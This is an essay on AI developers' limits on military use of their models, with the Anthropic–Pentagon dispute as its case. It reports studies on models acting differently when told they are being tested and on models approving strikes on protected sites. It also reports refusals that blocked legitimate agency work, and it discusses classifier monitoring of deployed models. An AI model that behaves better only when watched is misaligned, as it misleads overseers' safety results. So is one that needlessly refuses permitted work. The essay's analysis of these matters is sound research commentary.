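Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on military AI would be outdated six months after its adoption. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in the six months Rounds described.

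| Period | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (Trump's deadline for updating the directive) | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months (Rounds's estimate of how long a policy lasts) | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year (the directive's new review cycle) | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years (roughly the treaty timetable that most states wanted) | 6.7 | 100 times |

The best public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for two years, which is far from certain, the figure would be about 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

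A hundredfold increase in this measure would not make an army a hundred times stronger, because METR's tasks mainly involve software, while military power also depends on ammunition, sensors, radio links and trained people. The measure also uses a success rate of one half, which is useless for a weapon. It is probably a better guide to surveillance, which consists largely of processing data and can tolerate many errors if its operators are willing to suspect the wrong people.

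Rules also go out of date at different speeds. A limit on the size of a model might be obsolete within a year, but a rule that a person must approve each attack means the same thing however good the model is. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, says it was written to be adaptable to new technologies. Law can even come before a weapon is widely used, as it did in 1995, when members of the same UN convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The premise that AI develops faster than the law is therefore most convincing for detailed rules, such as how to test a particular kind of model, and much less convincing for basic ones.

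### Who can act in time

A developer and its military customer can each change their terms in a day. Hegseth needed only a memorandum to require "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and he could have forbidden a use the same way. The government took three days to act against Anthropic's Fable model in June. The developer is therefore rarely the only party able to act in time. It may be the only one both able and willing, but that is a weaker claim, because the customer may have considered the restriction and decided against it.

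The executive branch, however, has been much quicker to expand military AI than to supervise it. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have it working by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command normally requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports government auditors' finding that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026.

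This imbalance matters because the military will find it harder to give up a use once it has built an organisation around it. A small calculation shows how much difference that could make. Let p be the probability that the eventual law will forbid a use. Each month of the use does harm h if the law will forbid it and brings a benefit b if the law will allow it. Over a lag of L months, an interim limit prevents an expected harm of pLh and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)Lb, so it is worth having if

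p > b / (b + h)

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the limit makes sense only when the law is more likely than not to forbid the use. If the harm is five times the benefit, a probability above one in six is enough. A longer lag in regulation increases the harm and the benefit in the same proportion, so it is not in itself a reason for a limit.

Suppose h and b are equal, the lag lasts 24 months, and the military needs another 12 months to abandon a use it has come to rely on. The limit then prevents 36 months of possible harm but gives up 24 months of possible benefit, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. This somewhat supports the premise about irreversible harm, though less than its supporters might expect.

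A limit can also do irreversible harm. If a tired crew misses a missile that a banned autonomous defence system would have shot down, lifting the ban a year later does not undo the harm to the crew. The calculation also holds only if the limit stops the use, which it will not if a competitor supplies the same thing.

### When a missing rule is a decision

The main objection to this argument is that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule out on purpose. They may think existing law is adequate, or they may want commanders to have discretion. In those cases, a company that imposes its own rule is overruling the lawmakers, even if it calls the rule temporary.

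The argument that regulation comes too late can support a developer's limit on a military use that lawmakers have not considered or are still debating. Once lawmakers have considered a use and permitted it, regulation no longer lags behind it, so a developer that still objects needs a different argument.

Existing rules barely consider language models that suggest targets for people to approve. The directive is about weapons, and NOTUS notes that it contains no specific testing rules for this newer technology. CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition of a weapon system to include all the software used from finding a target to striking it. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the war, the United States hit a school by mistake and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, reportedly because out-of-date information still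 labelled the building as military. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who thinks the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it bear much more of the blame than Claude. Whoever was at fault, the lag argument gives a developer good grounds to set a limit here, such as requiring a check on the age of the data before its model proposes a target.

Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance fits the argument that regulation comes too late well, because that use is still under debate. The Senate draft would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association finds it less specific on surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does little to settle a disagreement about what the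 law should forbid.

The argument that regulation comes too late doesn't fit the developer's ban on fully autonomous weapons well, because the Pentagon considered such weapons in 2012 and again in 2023, and both times chose to review them instead of banning them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the Pentagon's directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Senate committee's draft encourages the use of such weapons and proposes a command for them.

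One reply on Anthropic's behalf is that these were decisions by the Pentagon and one committee, whereas Congress as a whole has not enacted anything. The authorization bill stalled over Iran, and House Republicans had arranged to attach a disputed voter identification measure to it. Neither problem concerned AI, so the delay is not evidence of what Congress thinks of autonomous weapons. Similarly, the Geneva talks required consensus, so their outcome does not show what most states wanted. But this reply is awkward for an American company, because its own government helped to weaken the text.

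The other reply, which may well be true, is that officials who approved autonomous weapons in 2012 or 2023 were not thinking of weapons run by today's language models. But if models improve tenfold in a year by METR's measure, a developer could call any permission out of date a year later, and no decision by lawmakers would ever count. To avoid this, the developer should have to name a particular fact the officials lacked, such as a newly discovered way its models fail, and explain why it would have changed their decision.

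The law of armed conflict applies in all of these cases. Whatever technology an attacker uses, it must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. The law lacks detail on how to comply with these duties when a machine does part of the work, such as how much testing is enough or how long a person needs to check a target. Some draft wording in the Geneva talks would have confined the new instrument mainly to clarifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Describing military AI as unregulated therefore makes the lag argument sound stronger than it is. The argument is a little stronger for domestic surveillance, since the law of armed conflict does not protect people from their own government in peacetime.

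### Whether private limits weaken the demand for law

An interim limit would defeat its own purpose if it made legislation less likely. Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that Anthropic's two bans have this effect. Gantt agrees with both bans but objects that nobody elected the company to set them. In Gantt's account, when a contract quietly stops an agency from doing something, nobody protests, no legislator calls a hearing, and the people who would have campaigned for a law have less reason to do so.

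The months after the dispute look like strong evidence against this. By mid-June, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff and Slotkin had each introduced a bill on autonomous weapons or military AI, and Senator Mark Kelly had introduced one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced another, which the Armed Services Committee largely adopted. The Arms Control Association attributes this activity to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. It describes the actions against Anthropic as part of the background, and also mentions Hegseth's January memorandum and Trump's June one. The war in Iran probably contributed too, so nobody can say how many of these bills would exist without Anthropic's refusal.

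But Gantt concedes that this standoff attracted attention, and claims only that it would not have done so if the Department had accepted the terms. The earlier history fits that claim quite well, since the Department used Claude under both bans for more than a year and the wave of bills came after it had rejected the bans. A limit that everyone accepts may reduce the pressure on Congress to act, while one that the government fights in public seems to increase it. Developers can't make a policy of picking fights, but they can at least publish their limits and ask for a law instead of leaving the limits in a confidential contract.

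Gantt also appeals to the history of surveillance law. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. The public was outraged, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it amended in 2008 after further abuses. Gantt concludes that lasting protection comes from exposure, outrage and legislation, and that the illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it. Yet this history also shows regulatory lag. One of the FBI's programmes against political groups ran from 1956 to 1971, so the 1978 law came too late for its targets. Waiting for a scandal may produce better laws, but it does not protect the people spied on before the scandal breaks.

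### A limit that ends when the law arrives

A developer that relies on the lag argument should say when its limit will end. Otherwise a limit that applies "until the law catches up" could last indefinitely. The Pentagon did something similar when it gave its original directive a ten-year term, which according to Lawfare ran out at the end of 2022. Ten years would be far too long for a company's temporary limit, but one year would match the directive's new review cycle.

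A developer could announce that it will not supply its model for the mass surveillance of its own country's residents until the legislature passes a statute on AI surveillance. The limit would expire after twelve months unless the developer renewed it and published its reasons. If the new statute banned the use, the developer's limit would be redundant. If the statute allowed the use under conditions, the developer would replace its ban with those conditions. If the legislature rejected a ban after a real debate, that would also count as a decision and end the limit. If the bill failed because of an unrelated dispute, the developer could renew the limit for another year.

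The developer would have to define its terms in advance. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. A contract could borrow the definition in the Pentagon's directive, but it should name the version. Otherwise the Pentagon could change the scope of the ban by revising the definition at its next annual review.

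What counts as law also matters. Trump's memorandum says that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reads it as requiring agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. If any official policy can end an interim limit, the memorandum arguably did so on 5 June. A developer that cares about democratic decisions has a good reason to insist on a statute, since the president can issue a memorandum without a vote. It should state that requirement before it knows what the president will write.

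If Congress enacted the Senate committee's draft unchanged, Anthropic would have to lift its ban on fully autonomous weapons under the lag argument, because the law would permit them subject to supervision, fail-safes and record-keeping. Whether it would also have to lift its surveillance ban would depend on how specific a law it had asked for. But Anthropic based the bans on concerns about unreliable models and fundamental rights, which do not depend on what Congress has enacted.

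Under the lag argument, a developer should defer to the law once there is one. This conflicts with the complicity argument, under which helping with a wrong is unacceptable even if the government permits it. A developer can use both arguments while there is no law, but it should tell its customer beforehand which one it will follow if a law later permits the use.

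## The argument that developers know their own models best

In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's two limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Department's operations. This is a humbler reason than conscience or gaps in the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email in its August ruling. Amodei made a similar argument on television on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, calling Anthropic "a good judge of what our models can do reliably" (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

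Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Language models sometimes fail in ways that would be disastrous in war.
2. The developer knows more about these failures than its military customer does.
3. Whoever knows that a model is unfit for a use should be the one to rule that use out.

There is decent evidence that models fail at military tasks. It is less clear that developers know more about those failures than an army that tests the models itself. Even if they do, that knowledge does not by itself give them the right to forbid a use.

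### What each side knows

A developer knows what went into the training data, how the model performed in tests, including unpublished ones, and what went wrong with earlier versions and for other customers. It can therefore warn a customer about problems the customer would not think to look for. For example, Anthropic told the Department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An intelligence officer who wants to stay within the law would welcome that warning.

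The military knows where it will use the model, what the likely targets are, who will check the output, and what it would do without the model. The alternative matters because a model that makes mistakes in 3 per cent of cases may be worse than a careful analyst but better than one at the end of a night shift. Anthropic cannot see what the Department types into Claude, so it knows only what the Department chooses to tell it about these circumstances.

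Suppose a developer has built a classifier, a program that sorts the objects in drone footage into military targets and civilian objects. In tests it correctly identifies 99 per cent of each. An army then uses it in two areas with 10,000 objects each.

| | Area with 100 military targets | Area with 5,000 military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Military targets flagged | 99 | 4,950 |
| Civilian objects flagged by mistake | 99 | 50 |
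| Total flagged | 198 | 5,000 |
| Civilian share of everything flagged | 50% | 1% |

In the first area, the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 civilian objects. That is 99 objects, the same as the number of real targets it finds, so half of what it flags is civilian, compared with only 1 per cent in the second area. The software is the same in both, so the developer, who knows the error rate, cannot tell from it whether using the classifier is safe. The army may have a fair idea of the mix of objects, but it cannot tell either unless it also knows the error rate. To bring the civilian share down to 1 per cent in the first area, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 civilian objects, so it would have to be about a hundred times more accurate on them.

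Safeguards also change the result. If a person in the first area checks every flag, catches nine in ten mistakes and never rejects a real target, about 10 of the 109 approved strikes, or 9 per cent, will still hit civilian objects. That is about ten times as many civilian objects per military target as the unsupervised system hits in the second area. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would forbid the unsupervised system and allow the supervised one.

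That makes it hard to justify such a ban by error rates alone. The best defence of the ban is probably that the mix of military and civilian objects in an area can change. If the armoured column in the second area drives into a town, the civilian share of what the classifier flags could climb towards 50 per cent, and nobody would be supervising the weapon who might notice.

### How well language models follow the law of armed conflict

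The simplest test is to ask a model for something plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent. These results are reassuring about crude misuse, but few officers would phrase an unlawful request so openly. Drinkall objects that refusing obvious crimes may reveal little about how a model handles ambiguous cases in a real conflict.

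Models also answer questions about the rules fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Average scores ran from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. But the questions test memory more than judgement. In one, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the model must choose which constraint applies. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The wrong ones are that no civilian may die and that civilians have no protection. A model can answer correctly without being able to work out whether 15 deaths would be excessive in that attack, which is what a commander needs to know.

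Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing judgement in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. The scenarios contained legal difficulties, such as human shields or a military post next to a protected building. Experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the model's recommendation respected.

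| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, while Amodei and Michael were exchanging contract drafts. The most compliant model tested, a public version of Claude, still broke the law on 8 per cent of the occasions when it could have. That supports Amodei's claim that such models were not ready to choose targets unsupervised. It also means that a military that replaced Claude to get fewer restrictions may have ended up with a model that breaks the law more often, although the models have changed since.

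The results need some caution, partly because three of the models tested, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, were also the judges, so each helped to mark its own answers. Li and colleagues compare the models with one another and not with human officers, who also misjudge proportionality. They go too far in calling refusals and compliance completely decoupled, because the three small models both refuse least and comply least. Their figures do show that, among the three leading models, refusing more often does not go with better judgement. Those three all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

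Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The leading models mostly got difficult questions of proportionality wrong, whereas the small ones often failed to identify hospitals as legally protected and approved strikes on them. The small models' errors matter for autonomous weapons because a weapon that has lost its radio link can use only the model it carries. Developers usually shrink such models further by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

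The setting also made a large difference, as it did for the imaginary classifier. On a separate 0-to-1 scale for the quality of its tactical decisions, Claude scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were about equal and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong. A developer therefore has no single error rate to give a customer, and would need to know where the customer was going to fight.

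A model's behaviour can also get worse over a sequence of decisions, as it did in Drinkall's simulated conflicts. In each simulation, six fictional countries, all run by the same model, spent 14 turns choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini 2.5 hit at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. With only 30 runs per model, the average number of civilian strikes differed reliably only between Gemini and Llama. These models are now old, and military staff would not normally list a refugee camp as a possible target. But a model that would refuse a direct request to bomb a hospital might still choose that option from a list on the tenth turn of a simulated war.

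All these results apply to real use only if models behave there as they do in tests. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Chupilkin asked 20 newer models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each model saw 32 scenarios ten times over, with and without an extra sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The sentence lowered the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models when the sentence was absent, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

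In practice, testers rarely tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested, and a model may have taken the sentence as an instruction to be humane. Still, if models can tell when they are being tested, both the developer's and the military's safety results may overstate how safe the models are.

Research on simulated robots shows another gap between tests and use. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette et al., 2026) tested language models as commanders of robot teams, with decisions such as which defender should ram an intruder. The simulated sensors detected everything in view perfectly, and the paper does not claim that its results carry over to real deployments. Similarly, if a developer lacks access to a military's sensors and operating areas, its own test results may not carry over to military use.

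### Not reliable enough, or wrong even if reliable

A developer has special knowledge of technical questions about its model, such as whether it is good enough yet for a particular use. But an engineer has no more expertise than a judge or a voter on moral or political questions, such as whether a use would be wrong however good the model was. Anthropic makes claims of both kinds, and its two limits can't be sorted cleanly into one technical and one moral.

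Amodei told CBS News that the company was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, which fits its complaint that today's models are unreliable. But he also worried about one person or a small group commanding an army of 10 million drones. Drones would obey an outrageous order that human soldiers could refuse. More accurate drones would make this problem worse, because the person in charge would depend even less on anyone else's consent.

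Anthropic objects mainly to surveillance itself, and its only technical objection is that Claude might collect too much. If a new version collected exactly what the user asked for, that objection would disappear, and the government would have a better tool for something Anthropic thinks it should not do. So the knowledge argument gives only weak and temporary support to the surveillance ban.

A limit based on unreliability should end when the model becomes reliable. As with a limit meant to last only until the law covers the issue, the developer should state in advance the condition for lifting it. It could promise to lift a ban once the model wrongly flags civilian objects no more often than trained crews do, under conditions agreed with the customer. According to Anthropic's evidence in the California case, a Claude model cannot be updated like ordinary software and has to be replaced entirely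 by a new one. Each replacement could trigger a review of the limits.

Some critics think the reliability argument should rule out more uses than Anthropic does. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief, supporting neither side, in which four organisations argue that Anthropic's position overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous uses, in which a person still takes part. The classifier example partly supports them, since 9 per cent of the supervised strikes in the first area still hit something civilian. If Anthropic sets a limit because of the risk of killing the wrong people, it should apply the same reasoning to target lists that people approve in a hurry.

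### From knowing to forbidding

A drug company knows more than most doctors about its product's side effects and has to disclose them. American doctors may still legally prescribe the drug for purposes the regulator never approved. Superior knowledge creates a duty to warn, but the doctor, who knows the patient, decides whether to prescribe the drug.

The CBS interviewer made a similar point about Boeing, which builds military aircraft without telling the military what to do with them. Amodei replied that aircraft have been around for a long time and generals understand them fairly well, whereas AI is new and changing very fast. That difference is a good reason for a developer to explain much more than Boeing does, but it doesn't yet justify forbidding any use, because a general who doesn't understand a model can learn what its developer knows.

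Warnings fall short when people other than the customer bear the risk. A patient can read the leaflet and decline the pill, but a family living near a target has no such choice. Warnings also fall short when the customer hears them and discounts them. Hegseth had already told his commanders to accept the risks of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, so another list of failure modes probably would not have changed his mind.

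In both situations, though, the ban no longer rests on the developer's extra knowledge. Once the customer has the facts and still wants to go ahead, the two sides disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle that. The developer may still decline to take part, but its reason is then the complicity argument, which is stronger when the developer knows the danger. That knowledge can create a duty to refuse, but it doesn't give the developer authority over what the military does next.

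The last days of the negotiations suggest that the main disagreement was about who would decide when Claude could run autonomous weapons, rather than about its reliability. The interviewer said the Pentagon claimed to have agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei answered that the Pentagon's draft contained phrases such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which in his view meant it had conceded nothing. This reading assumes both sides accepted that Claude should not run autonomous weapons for now.

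Joint testing would have suited the argument better than either side's contract language. Anthropic offered joint research to test prototypes in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. The developer could have supplied the error rates and the military the setting, as the classifier example requires. Anthropic said on 26 February that the Department had not accepted the offer, and Amodei added the next day that the Department wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. This is Anthropic's version of a private negotiation, and the Department may have seen the offer as another way for a supplier to keep control.

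### The military's own tests

The Department checks for itself what a developer's model can do. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the process to the California court, and the government relied on his description in its arguments. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the cloud companies and the Department test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise this work.

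This weakens the claim that the developer knows best. The Department has the human comparison that Li and colleagues lack, and it can design tests around its own missions. It therefore knows more about how a model fails at the Department's work, though the developer may know more about the model's failures in general.

Both sides made arguments in court that are hard to reconcile with what they said in the negotiations. Michael warned in his memorandum that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but as the court noted, the government never explained why its own tests would not find them. Either the tests would miss such flaws, and the Department needs the developer's knowledge more than it admitted, or they would find them, and it had less to fear. To show that it could not sabotage a deployed model, Anthropic stressed that the Department tests every model without the company's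 involvement and that the company can neither see nor change anything afterwards. That helped its defence, but a company that cannot see its model in the field can hardly claim to know how it performs there.

The military's tests deserve weight only to the extent that they are thorough, and they may not be. Hegseth wants to install new models quickly, and the Pentagon wants to cut its testing office's funding. If the tests become a formality, the developer's warnings may be the only serious ones the Pentagon gets.

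### Whether to believe the seller

A company that calls its own product unfit for a profitable use is usually more believable than one that praises its product. Anthropic put its defence business at risk by saying this about its own models. But it also had something to gain, because, as TechRadar points out, the developer would probably be blamed if a model in charge of a weapon hallucinated (made something up). A limit therefore protects the company's reputation as well as civilians, and a developer might call a use unsafe when it would only embarrass the company.

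*Selective Virtue* (2026), by a retired US Army officer in Small Wars Journal, makes a harsher criticism. It notes that Amodei has predicted AI will eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, yet Anthropic continues to build and profit from it. This may be a fair complaint about the company's sincerity, but it is irrelevant to whether Claude can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

People with less to gain than Anthropic share its view of autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was at the centre of the Pentagon's 2018 dispute with Google over Project Maven, said people might expect him to side with the Pentagon. But he called Anthropic's red lines reasonable and said language models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings", especially for fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic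 in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Briseño (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* that employees of both companies told the California court in June that lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight pose several risks.

This makes the technical claim more credible but Anthropic's position less special, because Shanahan did not need to train Claude to reach his conclusion. If a developer's judgement of its own model settled the matter, a company that declared its model ready to choose targets alone would have as much authority as one that said the opposite, and it could win a contract by saying so. In either case, a developer that relies on its knowledge of its model should show its test results to somebody who can check them,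 in confidence if necessary.

Developers now have a reason to be less frank about their models. Amodei had openly said that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. When the appeals court heard Anthropic's case in May, two of the three judges treated this as a reason for the government to be wary of the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." The court later upheld the designation, although the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Because all such models are unpredictable, there is reason to keep all of them out of unsupervised weapons, but little reason to replace one with another. A developer that watched the hearing might well say less about its models' failure modes, and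 the military would then know less about what it was buying.

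## Whether a developer can enforce its limits and keep them

To enforce a limit, someone has to notice a breach and then be able to stop or penalize it. After an American strike killed children at an Iranian school on the first day of the war, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. He did not know, according to The Intercept. Neither of Anthropic's two bans would have forbidden that use, but a developer that cannot find out whether its model played a part in a widely reported strike will struggle to find out whether a customer is secretly breaking the contract.

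A developer can refuse to sell its models to the military, but the military may still get them through other companies that license them and set their own terms. In 2023 OpenAI's policy still banned military use, yet the Pentagon could reach its models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which was not subject to that policy, according to TechRadar. Microsoft had a licence and the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer, so quite possibly nobody broke a contract. A developer that wants its refusal to cover such sales has to write it into every licence it grants.

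### A contract that the developer cannot check

The Department also used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to the military usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in August that the commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and makes users accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only recorded a risk score for each prompt and could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

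Anthropic also could not read the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. This meant that it could not sabotage the model, but also that it could not police how the Department used it.

If the Department had used Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the Department, a partner or a leak. It could then have withheld new models, but it could not have switched off the one already running. That is a real penalty for a customer that wants new models within 30 days of release. By METR's measure, a model that isn't updated for a year falls about tenfold behind the newest ones. But the penalty works slowly and would do little in the meantime for the people under surveillance.

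A lawsuit would probably not work any faster. Gantt expects federal judges to be deeply reluctant to stop a president from using AI in military operations. That would leave only the government's good faith, "which is precisely what Anthropic does not trust".

A supplier's threat to leave deters breaches only if the supplier is likely enough to discover them. Suppose the customer gains 1 from breaking a ban and loses 10 if the supplier leaves. If the supplier always leaves when it discovers a breach, the threat deters the customer only when the chance of discovery is above one in ten. Once the customer has several other suppliers, it might lose only 2, and the chance of discovery would have to be above one in two. The Department has been adding suppliers since February, so a contract term that nobody can monitor is weaker now than it was when Claude was the only model on the classified networks.

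As a partial remedy, a contract could let an auditor with a security clearance read the risk scores and report how many cases looked like breaches, without describing any mission. The scores would have to be designed to flag likely breaches, because surveillance can look like ordinary data processing. The Department would also have to agree, but it would be giving up much less than if it gave the developer a veto.

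### Refusals trained into the model

A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use, even when the developer cannot see the prompt. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes when The Intercept asked it to. Refusals work best when the request itself is clearly harmful, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, and work badly when the harm depends on the user's purpose. An analyst who asks a model to sort a million phone records by location may be looking for a kidnapper or for everybody who went to a protest, and the two prompts could be identical.

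Refusals also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude in 2025. The government's lawyers repeatedly raised the episode, but the District Court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. This looks like an ordinary case of a customer using the wrong version of a product. Still, if an agency sends 100,000 legitimate prompts a day and the model refuses 1 per cent of them, 1,000 requests fail each day. A health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a ship's crew under missile attack would need the model to work immediately.

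Military customers therefore have both an honest reason and a less honest one to want fewer refusals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal rates", wording OpenAI says it rejected, probably meant "little or no safeguards".

Anthropic has gone furthest in training a model to refuse on principle. Claude's constitution tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares such a refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that this right of refusal does not apply to the version of Claude that soldiers use. Abiri's claim is slightly stronger than Anthropic's remark to TIME, but people outside the company cannot easily rely on a limit that may not be present in the military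 model.

Trained refusals can also worry the customer. The government told the California court it was concerned that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral views. A developer that trains in a refusal without telling the customer is doing something close to that, whatever its motives. It should list the refusals before the sale, so that the military can test for them and the two sides can argue about them before the model is used where lives are at stake.

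### Models that the developer runs itself

OpenAI has kept more control over its model than Anthropic had. The model runs only in the cloud, which OpenAI says lets it verify independently that the Department respects its red lines, using classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the Department breaks the terms, and the Department would then have no copy of the model to keep running. OpenAI complains that other developers reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name them, but the complaint fits the court's description of Claude Gov fairly well.

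OpenAI's confidence that this design rules out fully autonomous weapons is harder to accept. A model that runs only on a server can't operate a drone that has to work without a radio link. But if the link works, the model could choose targets and send the coordinates to the drone. OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract to prevent this.

The contract might not help OpenAI enforce its limits, because it allows "all lawful purposes". If a classifier blocks a use that the Department considers lawful, OpenAI can cite its "full discretion" over safeguards and the Department can cite that permission. The extracts OpenAI has published do not settle which would prevail. In March neither side would release the full contract, as The Intercept (2026) complained, and the copy released in September still had the section on oversight blacked out.

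Google, by contrast, seems to have given up the authority to use whatever technical control it has. It reportedly promised to adjust its filters at the government's request, so they would not enforce a limit the government wanted removed. It also accepted that it has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

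Engineers who work beside the customer may notice things that no filter would, such as analysts who approve whatever the model suggests. The Intercept found that OpenAI's amended contract lets the company's engineers work in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". But their job under the contract is to help government staff install and use the system, not to inspect it. An engineer who sees a breach in a secret operation may also be forbidden to describe it to managers who lack the right clearance, which could leave OpenAI unable to act on it.

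### What counts as fully autonomous

Even perfect monitoring is useless if nobody can say what would count as a breach. A ban on fully autonomous weapons covers a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself after launch, but not a model on a server that proposes targets to an officer who has a few seconds to approve or reject each one. The second system falls outside the ban because a human approves each target, even though an officer who approves everything has no effect on which targets are attacked.

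In the previous section's example of an area with few military targets, a reviewer who caught nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes cut the civilian share of the strikes from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A hurried reviewer who caught one in ten would cut it only to 47 per cent, but the ban allows the classifier with either reviewer.

Hurried review has already been reported in practice. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. They reportedly knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

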